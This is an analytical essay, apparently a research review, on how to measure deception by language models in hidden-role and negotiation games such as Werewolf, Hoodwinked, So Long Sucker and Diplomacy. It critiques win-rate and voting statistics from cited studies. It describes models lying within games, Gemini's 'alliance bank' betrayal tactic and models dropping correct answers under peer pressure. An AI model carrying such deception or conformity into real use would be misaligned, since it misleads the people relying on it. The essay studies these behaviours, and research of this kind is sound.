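In SOCIALGYM's Werewolf, the werewolves' win rate is 17 percentage points lower with chat than without it. Their lies may have had no effect while the village's honest talk lowered their win rate by 17 points, or their lies may have raised it by 30 points while the honest talk lowered it by 47. We can't tell from the two win rates alone whether the lies were useless or very effective.

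A minority that wins more in silence may still deceive well when it speaks. GPT-5-mini is a possible example. With chat, its werewolves won 89% of their games against the other nine models, compared with an average of 73% for all models' werewolves in silence. When GPT-5-mini also played the village, its werewolves won only 37%. Only the villagers changed, which suggests that chat could raise a model's win rate against some opponents and lower it against others. He and colleagues don't report how GPT-5-mini's werewolves did in silence, so this remains a guess.

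Treating the effect as a sum is a simplification because the parts depend on each other. A werewolf gains by claiming to be the Seer only if villagers tend to believe such claims. If researchers could remove all honest reports but keep the lies, the lies would probably be much less effective too. There may therefore be no single number for what deception contributes, even in principle, because the effect of removing it would depend on what else was in the chat.

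We also can't assume the signs of the three terms. Coordination helps the majority only when its members coordinate against the right player. In Werewolf experiments, Zhang and colleagues prompted village-side agents to plan how they wanted to influence the others. This prompt alone raised the win rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but substantially lowered that of Qwen3-4B. When the prompts also told the agents to keep explicit track of who might hold which role, every model improved. The researchers conclude that persuasion is useful when aimed at the right target, and that otherwise stronger coordination can amplify mistaken suspicions.

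Talking can also hurt the minority. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write itself a Werewolf strategy guide from the rules alone. The guide recommended "probe votes", which meant announcing a vote against someone to see who would defend them. When the werewolves followed this advice, both of them called for probe votes on the first day in 95% of games, and the villagers responded by putting 82% of their votes on them. The werewolves' win rate fell from 37% to 18%. They were presumably trying to mislead, but would have done better to say nothing. The guide also hurt the village, whose win rate fell from 63% to 40% when the villagers used it instead.

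An increase in the minority's win rate with chat is similarly ambiguous. The minority's lies may be working, but its win rate can also rise because villagers sincerely persuade each other to exile an innocent player, even if the minority says nothing.

### What happens to the ratings

He and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings for Werewolf from the games without chat. The models ranked in nearly the same order as with chat, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be an identical order. The gap between the top and bottom models shrank from 725 points to 232.

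A 725-point lead means that the top model should beat the bottom one about 98% of the time, while a 232-point lead means about 79%. He and colleagues take this to mean that the models differ most in discussion. That seems right if discussion includes everything the models do in it, including listening. But the 493-point difference is not a measure of differences in deceptive skill, because a model's rating combines its games on both sides. The fall in GPT-5-mini's village win rate from 96% to 30% must account for part of the narrowing, and the village side was mostly telling the truth.

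### How far the result extends to stronger models

None of the ten models was among the strongest available in 2026. He and colleagues chose them to cover a range of sizes and developers, and seven are open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini scores 20.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several capability tests, and the other eight models with published scores are all below 8.

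It is unclear how the chat effect would change with better players. More capable werewolves should lie more convincingly, which would increase it, but more capable villagers should be harder to fool and make better use of the Seer's reports, which would reduce it. The games in which one model filled every seat, all played with chat, offer weak evidence. Werewolves won 37% of these games for GPT-5-mini and 40% for GPT-4o, the two highest-rated models, and between 50% and 90% for each of the other eight. Within this group, greater ability on both sides seems to have helped the village more. New games would be needed to test whether this holds for much stronger models.

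## What do votes and accusations show that win rates hide?

Votes show more directly than win rates whom each player suspected. A researcher who also knows what each player saw can check whether someone voted against their own evidence. O'Gara used votes this way in Hoodwinked, his text game about a killer in a locked house. The players were four OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier (GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). Newer models are much more capable, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but his method of inferring deception from votes still applies.

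### Hoodwinked with and without discussion

In the sample games that O'Gara prints, four players move between a hallway, a bedroom, a kitchen and a bathroom. An innocent player who finds the key can escape. The killer can kill anyone in the same room, and anyone else there sees it. After a murder, each survivor makes one statement of at most 50 tokens, and then all survivors vote simultaneously. The group banishes the player with the most votes, unless there is a tie for first place.

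When GPT-3.5 played every seat, the group banished the killer in 32 of 100 games without discussion and 43 of 100 with it. For GPT-3 Curie, the rates were 33% and 55%. O'Gara calls the Curie run "the same experiment", which suggests it also had 100 games per condition. The Curie percentages are consistent with 100 games but not with 50, which would give only even percentages. His results for each pairing of models list Curie's rate with discussion as 56%, not 55%.

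With 100 games per condition, the 95% interval for GPT-3.5's 11-point gain runs from about −2 to 24 points, so discussion may have made no difference. The interval for Curie's 22-point gain runs from about 9 to 35, which excludes zero. These results don't show that discussion helped Curie more than GPT-3.5, because the interval for the 11-point difference between their gains runs from −8 to 30.

Chance is a useful comparison here too. After a first murder there are three survivors. If each voted at random for any of the three, the killer would get at least two votes with probability

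3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27

or 26%. Some games have no vote and others have two, so this is only a rough guide, but the silent groups were probably not doing much better than guessing.

### What eyewitnesses lose and other players gain

The banishment rate combines the votes of players who know who the killer is with the votes of players who don't, so O'Gara counted eyewitnesses and non-witnesses separately. Eyewitnesses already know who the killer is, so if they vote less accurately after a discussion, something in it must have misled them. O'Gara attributes this to the killer's lies. Non-witnesses can learn from true reports but can also be misled by lies.

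Eyewitnesses played by Curie voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% of the time after it. Eyewitnesses played by GPT-3.5 voted for the killer every time, with or without discussion. With both models, players who had not witnessed the killing did better after discussion, and O'Gara puts their gain at 22 percentage points.

But eyewitnesses are the hardest players to fool, so a lie can succeed without changing their votes. In one of the sample games, Bob kills Tim in the kitchen in front of Sally. Sally reports it, and Bob answers that he was in the hallway and that Sally is shifting the blame. Lena, who saw nothing, says it must be one of the two. Sally votes correctly for Bob, but his lie works on Lena, who joins him in voting for Sally. Bob then kills Lena and wins. In another sample game, a witness and a killer contradict each other similarly, and the third player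 believes the witness. So although GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses always voted correctly, its killers may still have deceived other players.

The non-witnesses' gain is also harder to explain than it looks. Averaged over O'Gara's pairings of different models, only about 20% of murders had an eyewitness. After a first murder, two innocent players remain. If neither saw it, both are non-witnesses, and if one saw it, only the other is. The share of non-witness votes cast by someone who could have heard an eyewitness's report is therefore at most

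0.2 / (0.2 + 2 × 0.8) = 11%

Even if discussion corrected every one of those votes, non-witness accuracy would rise by only 11 points. Unless Curie's killers were much more careless than average, at least half of the 22-point gain must have come from something other than eyewitness reports. Players may have told each other where they had been and with whom, or killers may have revealed themselves by what they said.

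### Were Curie's eyewitnesses misled?

The 12-point fall in Curie's eyewitness accuracy is O'Gara's most direct evidence that lies changed votes, but it may be noise. He does not say how many eyewitness votes he used to calculate it. Games averaged about 1.4 murders, a fifth of them witnessed, so 100 games would produce about 28 witnessed murders. With 28 votes in each condition, the interval for the change would run from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 10. He would have needed about 95 eyewitness votes, or roughly 340 games, per condition to exclude zero.

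If the fall is real, the eyewitnesses may have conformed to the others without believing them. Language models often abandon a correct answer when everyone else contradicts it. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 open-weight models facing a unanimous wrong group dropped their own correct answer on an average of 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of factual questions with free-form answers.

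How often a model conforms depends on how many agents oppose it. In one protocol of *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three. A single supporter doesn't necessarily reduce conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models of up to 4 billion parameters gave in 27.8% of the time when all seven peers opposed them and 29.2% when one peer took their side. The rate dropped to 3.5% only when four peers took their side.

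Whether conformity counts as being misled depends on whether the model changed its mind or only its answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested this with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For instance, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to identify Spain first and then Madrid. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. With three peers, between 8% and 90% of agents conformed, depending on the model. With one peer, at most 10% did.

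Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal activations at the point where they answered again. In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the wrong answer still represented the original intermediate step ("Spain") clearly more often than an unrelated control. This result is suggestive, but Ni and Zou point out that representing something is not the same as believing it. The model can work out "Spain" again from the question, and the same agents also represented the country behind their peers' answer.

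In Hoodwinked, an eyewitness might vote with the others while still knowing who the killer is. The discussion would then have changed the vote without creating a false belief. After the first murder, an eyewitness hears from only two other players, the killer and another innocent. If conformity caused the eyewitnesses' errors, they should cluster in games where the other innocent sided with the killer. If the killer's story was convincing on its own, eyewitnesses should also vote wrongly when only the killer contradicted them. We could check this using the game data O'Gara published.

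A longer prompt might also have distracted the eyewitnesses. At 50 tokens per statement, the first discussion adds at most about 150 tokens between the murder and the vote. Any cuts O'Gara made to overlong prompts removed the earliest turns first, so the murder should normally have stayed in the prompt. Distraction therefore seems a weaker explanation than it would be in a long game, though Curie was a weak model and voted wrongly 18% of the time even without discussion.

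Some of the voting errors may not be mistakes about who the killer is. O'Gara said in a reply to a reader that he deliberately let players vote to banish themselves, and that smaller models did so more often. When a killer accuses the eyewitness, her name appears in the discussion just before she votes. If she then votes for herself, she is unlikely to have been persuaded that she is the murderer.

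### Do stronger killers win by talking?

O'Gara claims more broadly that more advanced models are better killers because they deceive better in discussion. He ran 50 or 100 games for every pairing of killer model and innocent-player model. The table shows how often the group banished the killer.

| Innocent players | Ada as killer | Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
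| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

The four killer models form six pairs, and comparing the two killers in each pair against each of the four innocent models gives 24 comparisons. The group banished the more advanced killer less often in 18 of them. On average, it banished the less advanced killers in 51% of games and the more advanced ones in 36%.

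Sixteen of those 18 comparisons set GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 against Ada or Curie, and the newer model did better in every comparison of that kind. The more advanced model did better in only two of the eight comparisons that set Curie against Ada or GPT-4 against GPT-3.5. The table therefore shows one large difference, between the GPT-3 models and their successors, and no steady trend. OpenAI also trained the successors differently, so size may not be the reason.

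*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) simplifies the finding when it cites Hoodwinked for the claim that GPT-4's killers got away more often than those of smaller models. GPT-4's killers did get away more often than Ada's and Curie's. But when Ada or Curie played the innocents, GPT-4's killers got away less often than GPT-3.5's.

O'Gara argues that talk made the difference and tries to rule out the killers' actions as an explanation. More advanced killers committed 20% of their murders in front of an eyewitness, compared with 21% for less advanced ones, and they killed about as many players per game (1.40 and 1.38). Eyewitnesses voted for the two groups at similar rates, and the more advanced killer did better in 55% of comparisons. Non-witnesses, who depend on the discussion, were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of 24 comparisons.

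This doesn't rule out actions, because a murder can leave evidence even if nobody sees it. Players know who is in the room with them, so if Lena and Sally were together when Tim died elsewhere, each can work out that the fourth player killed him. A killer who waits until the others are apart avoids leaving this evidence, but doesn't change the share of murders that are witnessed. More advanced killers waited longer before their first murder in 75% of comparisons.

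More innocent players also escaped from them in 79% of comparisons, and escapes can protect a killer. If one innocent player has escaped and another is dead, the last one faces the killer alone. They vote for each other, and the tie means the killer isn't banished, however certain the innocent player is. Escapes could therefore lower the banishment rate without any persuasion, although they wouldn't explain why non-witnesses voted for the wrong player.

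Silent games for each pairing would have tested the claim, but O'Gara reports them only for Curie and GPT-3.5, each playing against itself. The banishment rates in those games were almost identical, which fits his view, but the two sets of games differ in both the killer and the innocent players. A better test would keep the Curie innocents and change only the killer. With discussion, Curie innocents banished Curie killers in 56% of games and GPT-3.5 killers in 12%. If that 44-point gap remained in silent games, actions would explain it. If it disappeared, discussion would explain it, but we still wouldn't know whether GPT-3.5 had persuaded the other players or Curie had incriminated itself.

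A more recent study offers little support for the general claim that better models are better deceivers. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, ran more than 8,700 games of Among Us with 21 models and asked the players what they believed during meetings. Win-based ratings correlated at 0.81 with skill at detecting impostors, but impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with how well they deceived. Among open-source models, detection improved with size but deception did not. With about 20 models, the interval around 0.22 runs from roughly −0.25 to 0.60, so a moderate link remains possible.

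### Which votes to compare

Accuracy is most informative when we separate voters by what they knew. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each role identified others correctly in eight-player Werewolf. Across six line-ups of models, the Seer and Witch did so 51% to 88% of the time and ordinary villagers 39% to 66%. The study had no silent condition, so we can't tell how much of the villagers' accuracy came from the informed players' reports. In SOCIALGYM, which has a silent condition, ordinary villagers' accuracy fell to chance without chat.

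The safest comparison uses only the first vote of each game. Only games that last long enough have later votes, and chat affects which games do. In SOCIALGYM's Werewolf, villagers who exile a fellow villager on the first day have usually lost, so second-day votes come mostly from games that started well. He et al. found that GPT-5-mini's villagers voted for a werewolf 73% of the time on the first day and 86% on the second, while Qwen3-4B's went from 45% to 14%. An average over both days would depend on how many games reached a second day.

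Accuracy also misses whether players vote together. Suppose that exiling a werewolf takes the votes of all three remaining villagers, and that each of them votes for him half the time. If they decide independently, they exile him one time in eight. If they always vote alike, they exile him half the time, with exactly the same accuracy. A simple measure of concentration is the chance that two ballots from the same vote name the same player:

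concentration = Σ vᵢ(vᵢ − 1) / [V(V − 1)]

Here V is the number of ballots and vᵢ is the number that name player i. Five ballots split 3–1–1 give 30%, and a unanimous vote gives 100%. If five players each vote at random for one of the other four, the expected value is 3/16, or about 19%.

The share of majority players' votes that go to innocents adds little information beyond their voting accuracy unless we also know which innocents they chose. Qwen3-1.7B's villagers voted for a werewolf only 16% of the time, compared with 43% expected from random voting. Werewolves may have steered them towards innocent players, but He and colleagues also count votes for dead players as wrong, and a confused model could cast many of those. If the werewolves were responsible, the wrong votes should fall on players the werewolves had accused.

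High voting accuracy can mislead as well. In Insider, Qwen3-1.7B's Citizens cast 75% of their votes for the hidden player, while GPT-5-mini's Citizens cast 27%, which is about chance. Qwen3-1.7B's Citizens asked such poor questions that the Insider usually had to name the secret word itself, which exposed its role. GPT-5-mini's Citizens worked out the word together, so a correct guess didn't show who the Insider was.

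The table shows how votes would differ between games with chat and games without it under each explanation. "Informed" voters are those with direct evidence, such as an eyewitness or a Seer who has found a werewolf.

| If the main effect of chat is | Informed voters' accuracy | Other majority voters' accuracy | Concentration | Wrong votes fall on | Players switch votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
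| Sharing true facts | Stays the same | Rises | Rises, mostly on the minority | Fewer players, with no clear pattern | An informed player's report |
| Coordination alone | Stays the same or falls | Stays near chance | Rises | One innocent player per vote | Any clear call for a vote |
| The minority's lies | Falls or stays the same | Falls below its silent level | Rises or falls | Players the minority accused | An accusation by the minority, even a lone one |
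| Conformity | Falls when the others disagree | Depends on what most players say | Rises | The most popular target | Several players naming the same target |
| Distraction | Falls | Stays the same or falls towards chance | Falls | Anyone, including the voter or dead players | No particular statement |

Several of these effects usually occur together, and they can cancel out in an average, as they can in a win rate. It helps to separate votes in which an informed player spoke from those in which nobody had direct evidence. If other voters do worse with chat than in silence when nobody had direct evidence, the minority's lies become a more plausible explanation, though honest mistakes that spread through the group could have the same result.

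### Following an accusation is not always being persuaded

Vote switches after an accusation can show influence, but only if we know how the other players would have voted without it. In Survivor and Dead Last, GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive model by He and colleagues' measure. After its first call to vote someone out, 74% of the other players' votes went to that person, who left the game 69% of the time. This may partly be because GPT-5-mini was good at naming players whom the others already wanted to remove. Comparing the results with random voting doesn't rule this out. A better baseline is the share of votes that the accused player receives when the same deal is played without chat, averaged over several replays because votes also vary by chance.

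The same difficulty affects studies of who votes with whom. Fu, in *Who's the Impostor?*, used 90,720 games in which three players share a secret word and a fourth, the impostor, has a related one. The players describe their words and then vote. Fu treated the votes as a network and found that a player's centrality in it correlated at about 0.87 with how efficiently that player formed coalitions. A central player may have led the others, but three players who noticed the same odd description would also vote alike without influencing one another. Both quantities also describe voting patterns, so some of the correlation may come from how they are defined.

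Models' skill at detecting the impostor correlated less strongly with results, at about 0.61, and the correlation was not statistically significant in Fu's data (p = 0.17). A silent version of the game would not help distinguish leading from agreeing, because the descriptions are the only evidence the players have.

Fu's randomised speaking order provides firmer evidence of influence, because differences in the results can't come from more persuasive players choosing the better position. Speaking in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.64. An experiment the size of O'Gara's, with its margin of about 13 points either way, could not have detected an effect that small.

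## Do the same models come out ahead with and without chat?

Chat can change win rates a great deal without changing which model is best. If every model wins ten more games in a hundred when players can talk, the ranking stays the same. To learn whether some models depend on chat more than others, we have to compare their chat effects:

difference in chat effects = (A with chat − A without) − (B with chat − B without)

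The difference between two models' chat effects is called a difference-in-differences. Suppose model A wins 60% of its games with chat and 50% without, while model B wins 55% and 30%. The chat effects are 10 points for A and 25 for B, so A's effect minus B's is −15. Subtracting A's lead without chat (20 points) from its lead with chat (5 points) gives the same number. A wins more often than B in both conditions, but chat removes most of its lead. The ranking would reverse only if chat turned A's lead into a deficit.

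### Why silence can make models look alike

A large difference in chat effects doesn't show that one model talks better than another. In silence, players may have so little to go on that no model can do much better than the rest. Suppose that skill decides a share s of the games, that A wins a share a of those and B a share b, and that luck decides the other games and favours neither. Then

A's lead = s × (a − b)

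Suppose model A wins 80% of the games that skill decides, model B wins 50% of them, and the two do equally well in the rest. A then leads by 27 points when skill decides 90% of games and by 3 points when it decides 10%. If adding or removing chat caused that shift, the models' chat effects would differ by 24 points, even though A's advantage in games decided by skill stayed the same. That advantage might also come from remembering the evidence better rather than from deception or persuasion.

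Dead Last is an extreme case because every model is at or below 2% in silence. The difference between any two models' chat effects is therefore almost the same as the gap between them with chat. The squeeze may also explain part of He and colleagues' Werewolf result, in which silence narrowed the ratings but hardly changed their order, because villagers who vote at chance have little opportunity to show how well they reason.

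If silent players vote no better than chance, the ranking of models without chat means little. Researchers can check for this by comparing each condition with chance as well as with the other condition. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) points out that studies usually report the gain from communication without putting either condition on a common scale. It scores every elimination in its 7,416 games of Mafia against the exact rate at which random voting would have eliminated a Mafia member. This comparison can expose an uninformative ranking, but it can't recover differences between models that the silent games didn't show.

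### So Long Sucker

A set of So Long Sucker games from January 2026 shows how easy it is to confuse the effect of chat with something else. The game theorists Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik developed the game in 1950, according to *So Long Sucker* (2024). Four players start with chips of their own colour and take turns playing them onto piles. A chip that matches the one beneath it captures the pile. Players who run out of chips must get some from someone else or drop out, and the last player left wins.

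Players have no hidden roles. They need allies to survive, but only one player can win, so they keep secret when they intend to turn on each other.

Apart Research's *Deception Scales* gives win rates for four models in games with and without chat, with either three or seven chips per player. The three-chip games lasted about 17 turns and the seven-chip games about 55.

| Model | Short, silent | Short, talking | Long, silent | Long, talking |
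|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

The project's best-known claim is that Gemini comes to dominate as the game gets more complex. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that Gemini's win rate rose from 9% to 90% and concludes that deception scales with capability. But the 9% comes from short games without chat and the 90% from long games with chat, so both the length and the chat changed.

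We can split the 81 points between game length and chat in two ways. If we lengthen the silent game first, Gemini goes from 9.3% to 70%, and adding chat then takes it to 90%, so about 61 points come from length and 20 from chat. If we add chat to the short game first, Gemini goes from 9.3% to 34.9%, and lengthening the game then takes it to 90%, so about 26 points come from chat and 55 from length. Length accounts for most of the rise in both orders, though neither order is the correct one.

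The order in which we lengthen the game and add chat matters more for GPT-OSS. If we lengthen the game first, length accounts for 47 points of the reported 57-point fall, from 67% to 10%, and chat accounts for 10. If we add chat first, length accounts for 23 points and chat for 35.

A follow-up article, also titled *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, gives Gemini's win rates as 9%, 40% and 70% for games with three, five and seven chips. It attributes the rise to manipulation that compounds over time. But the 9% and 70% figures match those from the silent games, in which Gemini couldn't persuade anyone by talking. Its most striking trick, offering to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then declaring the bank closed, required chat. In the silent games, Gemini may have misled the others through its moves, or it may just have played long games well.

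Chat also raised Gemini's win rate by 20 points in long games and 26 in short ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea that its chat becomes more effective as games get longer, because a model that already wins 70% of silent games can gain at most 30 points.

### How much can so few games show?

The leaderboard *SLS-Bench v1* lists 43 three-chip games, 20 five-chip games and 10 seven-chip games next to win rates that match the win rates in the silent games. The games with chat seem to have had the same counts, since their percentages fit and doubling the 73 listed games gives the project's total of 146. Gemini's rise from 70% to 90% in seven-chip games is therefore from seven wins in ten games to nine. If chat made no difference, a gap that large would still occur by chance more than half the time.

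The short games give better evidence than the long ones. Without chat, GPT-OSS won 29 short games and Gemini won 4. With chat, GPT-OSS won 14 and Gemini won 15. The difference in their chat effects is 60 points, with a 95% interval from about 29 to 92. In the long games the difference is 30 points, but the interval runs from −32 to 92, which is too wide to support almost any conclusion.

So chat probably changed which model did best in short games, provided the games were otherwise alike. That is a big assumption, because *SLS-Bench v1* describes its data as "exploratory" and "opportunistic" and warns that the models did not all face the same opponents in the same configurations at the same time.

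Even if we accept the 60 points, they don't measure how persuasive Gemini was. One of these four models wins every game, so a model can win more games only if others win fewer. With chat, GPT-OSS won 15 fewer short games and Qwen one fewer, while Gemini won 11 more and Kimi 5 more. We would see this pattern if talking let the other players agree to gang up on the strongest one, and Gemini could have benefited from that without persuading anyone.

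The planned second version of the benchmark should make this comparison easier. Each model will take one seat against the same three opponents, and silent and talking games will be scored separately. But the planned minimum of 20 games per configuration is too few. For two models that win about half their games, the estimated difference in how much chat changes their win rates would have a margin of error of roughly 44 percentage points.

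### Diplomacy with and without messages

People have long played the board game Diplomacy both with and without negotiation. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and fight over territories called supply centres. They negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. In the silent version, known as gunboat or no-press Diplomacy, they must judge each other's intentions from moves alone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Meta AI introduced separate systems for the two versions in 2022, Diplodocus for gunboat and Cicero for the full game.

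Cicero combined a language model with a planning system, and its success against people did not show which part was responsible. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) concluded that Cicero relied on strategy and was still limited as a communicator.

Part of their evidence comes from 180 games that Cicero played against itself, in which three randomly chosen seats could send messages and the other four could not. The messages were either in normal language, limited to game actions, or taken at random from old games. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The best kind of message added 0.2 more than random messages did, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9.

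The 0.2 comes from a comparison with random messages, so it doesn't measure what Cicero would lose by saying nothing. The interval is also wide enough to include a useful effect, since the board has only 34 supply centres, an average of fewer than five per player.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with two to four humans in each, and Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would be expected to win about 14 if all players were equally good. To measure persuasion, the researchers asked players to enter their planned orders before talking. An attempt succeeded if a player then submitted an order that another player had suggested and that was not in the original plan. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1% of their attempts, and Cicero persuaded humans in 10.9% of its attempts.

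This is good evidence that Cicero could win while being less persuasive than the people it beat. It doesn't show that Cicero's messages contributed nothing, because the humans never played against Cicero with its messages turned off.

Later studies replaced Cicero with general-purpose language models, and in one of them the leader changed. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six models in a four-agent version of Diplomacy. Adding negotiation moved OpenAI's o1 from first place to fourth, as its final count of supply centres fell from 17 to 10. GPT-4o's count rose from 15 to 17.

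Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupted o1's planning. But in their data, the success rate of o1's attack orders rose from 44% to 83% when it could negotiate, which makes that explanation less convincing. o1 also sent the most peaceful messages of the six models, so it may have made agreements and then attacked less. The paper reports supply-centre counts without margins of error, so the change of leader could be partly luck.

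In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) observed that OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even as its army grew. They similarly suspected that this made it reluctant to take territory from its allies, and tested the idea by running o3 and Kimi K2 without messages. Their game score adds up years survived and supply centres held, with a bonus for winning early. On this score, o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi K2 without messages (p = 0.021) and 0.65 points higher with them (p = 0.79).

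o3's lead was about 2.5 points larger without chat than with it, but the 95% interval for this difference-in-differences, using standard errors worked out from the p-values, runs from −3.0 to 7.9. So although only the lead without chat is statistically significant, the results don't establish that chat reduced o3's lead. They are compatible with the explanation about allies and also with chat making no difference.

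Small samples are also a problem in Coup, a card game in which players bluff about which cards they hold. Saba Imran ran 53 games among six models, some with public discussion and some without. The two GPT-5 models came out ahead overall, but Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to beat GPT-5-mini without discussion. If the games were split evenly between the two conditions, each model would average only four or five wins per condition, so one or two games could reverse the order of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

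### A ranking also depends on the opponents

Researchers remove chat for every player at once, so the measured effect of chat depends on a model's opponents as well as the model itself. GPT-5-mini's results as a werewolf suggest that with different opponents, chat could even help a model it had hurt, or hurt one it had helped.

Elo ratings only compare players with others in the same pool, so chat can't raise every model's rating, even if it helps them all. If a model's rating is 100 points lower with chat, the others may have gained more from it.

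In So Long Sucker, both Gemini's behaviour and its results changed with its opponents. The follow-up article reports 23 mentions of the alliance bank against other models and none in 16 games between four copies of Gemini, which mostly discussed taking turns fairly. Each copy won about a quarter of these games, but four copies of any model would average that, regardless of skill.

The article also contrasts Gemini's 70% win rate against other models with its 3.7% win rate against humans, and infers that AI deception works on AIs but not on humans. But the 70% comes from games without chat, while the games with humans had chat. Humans won 88.4% of those games, leaving the three AI players in each game an average of 3.9%. Gemini did about as well as the typical AI against a much stronger opponent, so we can't tell from its win rate whether its deception had stopped working.

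Giving every model the same opponents makes the comparison fairer. Duffy and colleagues always had the tested model play France and had Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, play the other six powers. Their rankings therefore show how well models play France, one of the easier powers, against weak opponents. Kimi K2 played aggressively against weak opponents but was much more restrained against stronger ones, so the effect of chat on its results might also change with the opponents.

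We can't yet say how the strongest models of 2026 compare, because nobody appears to have published matched games with and without chat for them.

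## How can players deceive when nobody may speak?

A werewolf who votes against a fellow werewolf can pass for a villager without saying anything. This works because observers infer a player's role from who would be likely to make the same move, so a hidden player gains by acting as an innocent one would.

Deceiving people this way often sets back the deceiver's own side more than lying would. The werewolf may lose his partner, a sacrifice he wouldn't have to make to write a false alibi. A hidden player therefore has to decide how much of its side's progress to give up to gain trust.

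### How a Spy buys trust with a successful mission

We can calculate what that trust is worth in Resistance. Two Spies hide among three loyal players. Each member of a mission team secretly chooses success or failure. Loyal members must choose success, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. Everyone sees how many members chose failure, but not which ones. The loyal side wins after three successful missions, and the Spies win after three failed ones.

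Suppose Ruth is loyal. Ben and Carla go on the first mission, while Dev and Ed stay behind with her. Ruth knows that two of the other four players are Spies, which leaves six equally likely pairs. Ben belongs to three of them, so she starts with a 1/2 probability that he is a Spy.

If Spies always sabotage, a success proves to Ruth that Ben and Carla are both loyal. Dev and Ed must then be the Spies.

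Now suppose that each Spy on a team lets the mission pass half the time, and that Ruth knows this. The mission is certain to succeed if the Spies are Dev and Ed. It succeeds half the time if the team contains one Spy, which is true of four pairs, and a quarter of the time if the Spies are Ben and Carla. Weighting each pair by these chances gives

suspicion of Ben after a success = (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4) / (1 + 4 × 1/2 + 1/4) = 5/13

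or 38%. The three terms on top are the pairs that include Ben. If he is in fact a Spy, he has bought some trust without saying a word.

Ruth still knows that there are two Spies, so suspecting Ben less means suspecting others more. Her suspicion of Dev and Ed rises to 8/13, or 62%, each. If the Spies are Ben and Dev, she now suspects Ed, who is loyal, more than she suspects Ben.

More generally, if each Spy lets a mission pass with probability q, suspicion of a team member after a success is

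(2q + q²) / (1 + 4q + q²)

| How often a Spy lets the mission pass | Suspicion of each team member after a success | Suspicion of each player left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% |
| 1 time in 10 | 15% | 85% |
| Half the time | 38% | 62% |
| 9 times in 10 | 48% | 52% |
| Always | 50% | 50% |

A Spy gains the most trust by letting a mission succeed when Spies rarely do so. If Ruth wrongly believes that Spies never do, Ben can clear himself completely by letting one mission succeed. But the trick works less well as observers come to expect it, and the Spies can use it only twice, because they lose the game on the third success.

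If Carla is loyal, her view is different because she knows what she chose. After a success, her suspicion of Ben falls from 1/2 to 1/3. After a failure, she knows that he is a Spy, while Ruth can only raise her suspicion of each team member to 3/5. In a silent game, Carla can't tell Ruth what she knows. Chat might help less than we would expect, though, since Ben could accuse Carla in the same words.

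A Spy who lets a mission pass seems to meet the definition of deception used here. Spies win when missions fail, so a Spy with nobody to mislead would normally sabotage. But a language model might let a mission pass because it misread the rules, so one successful mission doesn't show that a Spy on the team was trying to deceive anyone.

### Playing Avalon without language

Avalon is a version of Resistance with extra roles. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents an Avalon agent called DeepRole and leaves out natural-language communication. DeepRole makes the same sort of calculation as Ruth, but for all 60 ways of assigning the roles to five players. After each public event, it multiplies the probability of each assignment by the chance that players with those roles would have acted as they did. It also rules out impossible assignments,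 such as those in which both members of a failed two-person mission are loyal.

DeepRole chooses its moves using counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly simulates play and shifts probability towards the moves that would have turned out better. Neural networks trained through self-play estimate each side's chances of winning, so DeepRole doesn't have to search to the end of the game. A Spy that gave itself away by always sabotaging would tend to do badly in those simulations, so the method is likely to let some missions succeed.

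Serrino and colleagues ran more than 20,000 simulated games for each line-up they tested, and DeepRole beat the other agents, including one programmed to reason by strict logic. It also played online with people and did better than the human players, both as a teammate and as an opponent.

DeepRole therefore didn't need language to play a hidden-role game well. We can't tell from its overall record how much of its success came from deception, because it also played loyal roles, where it had to work out who the Spies were. DeepRole was also trained for this one game, so a language model that has never practised silent Avalon may not find the same tricks.

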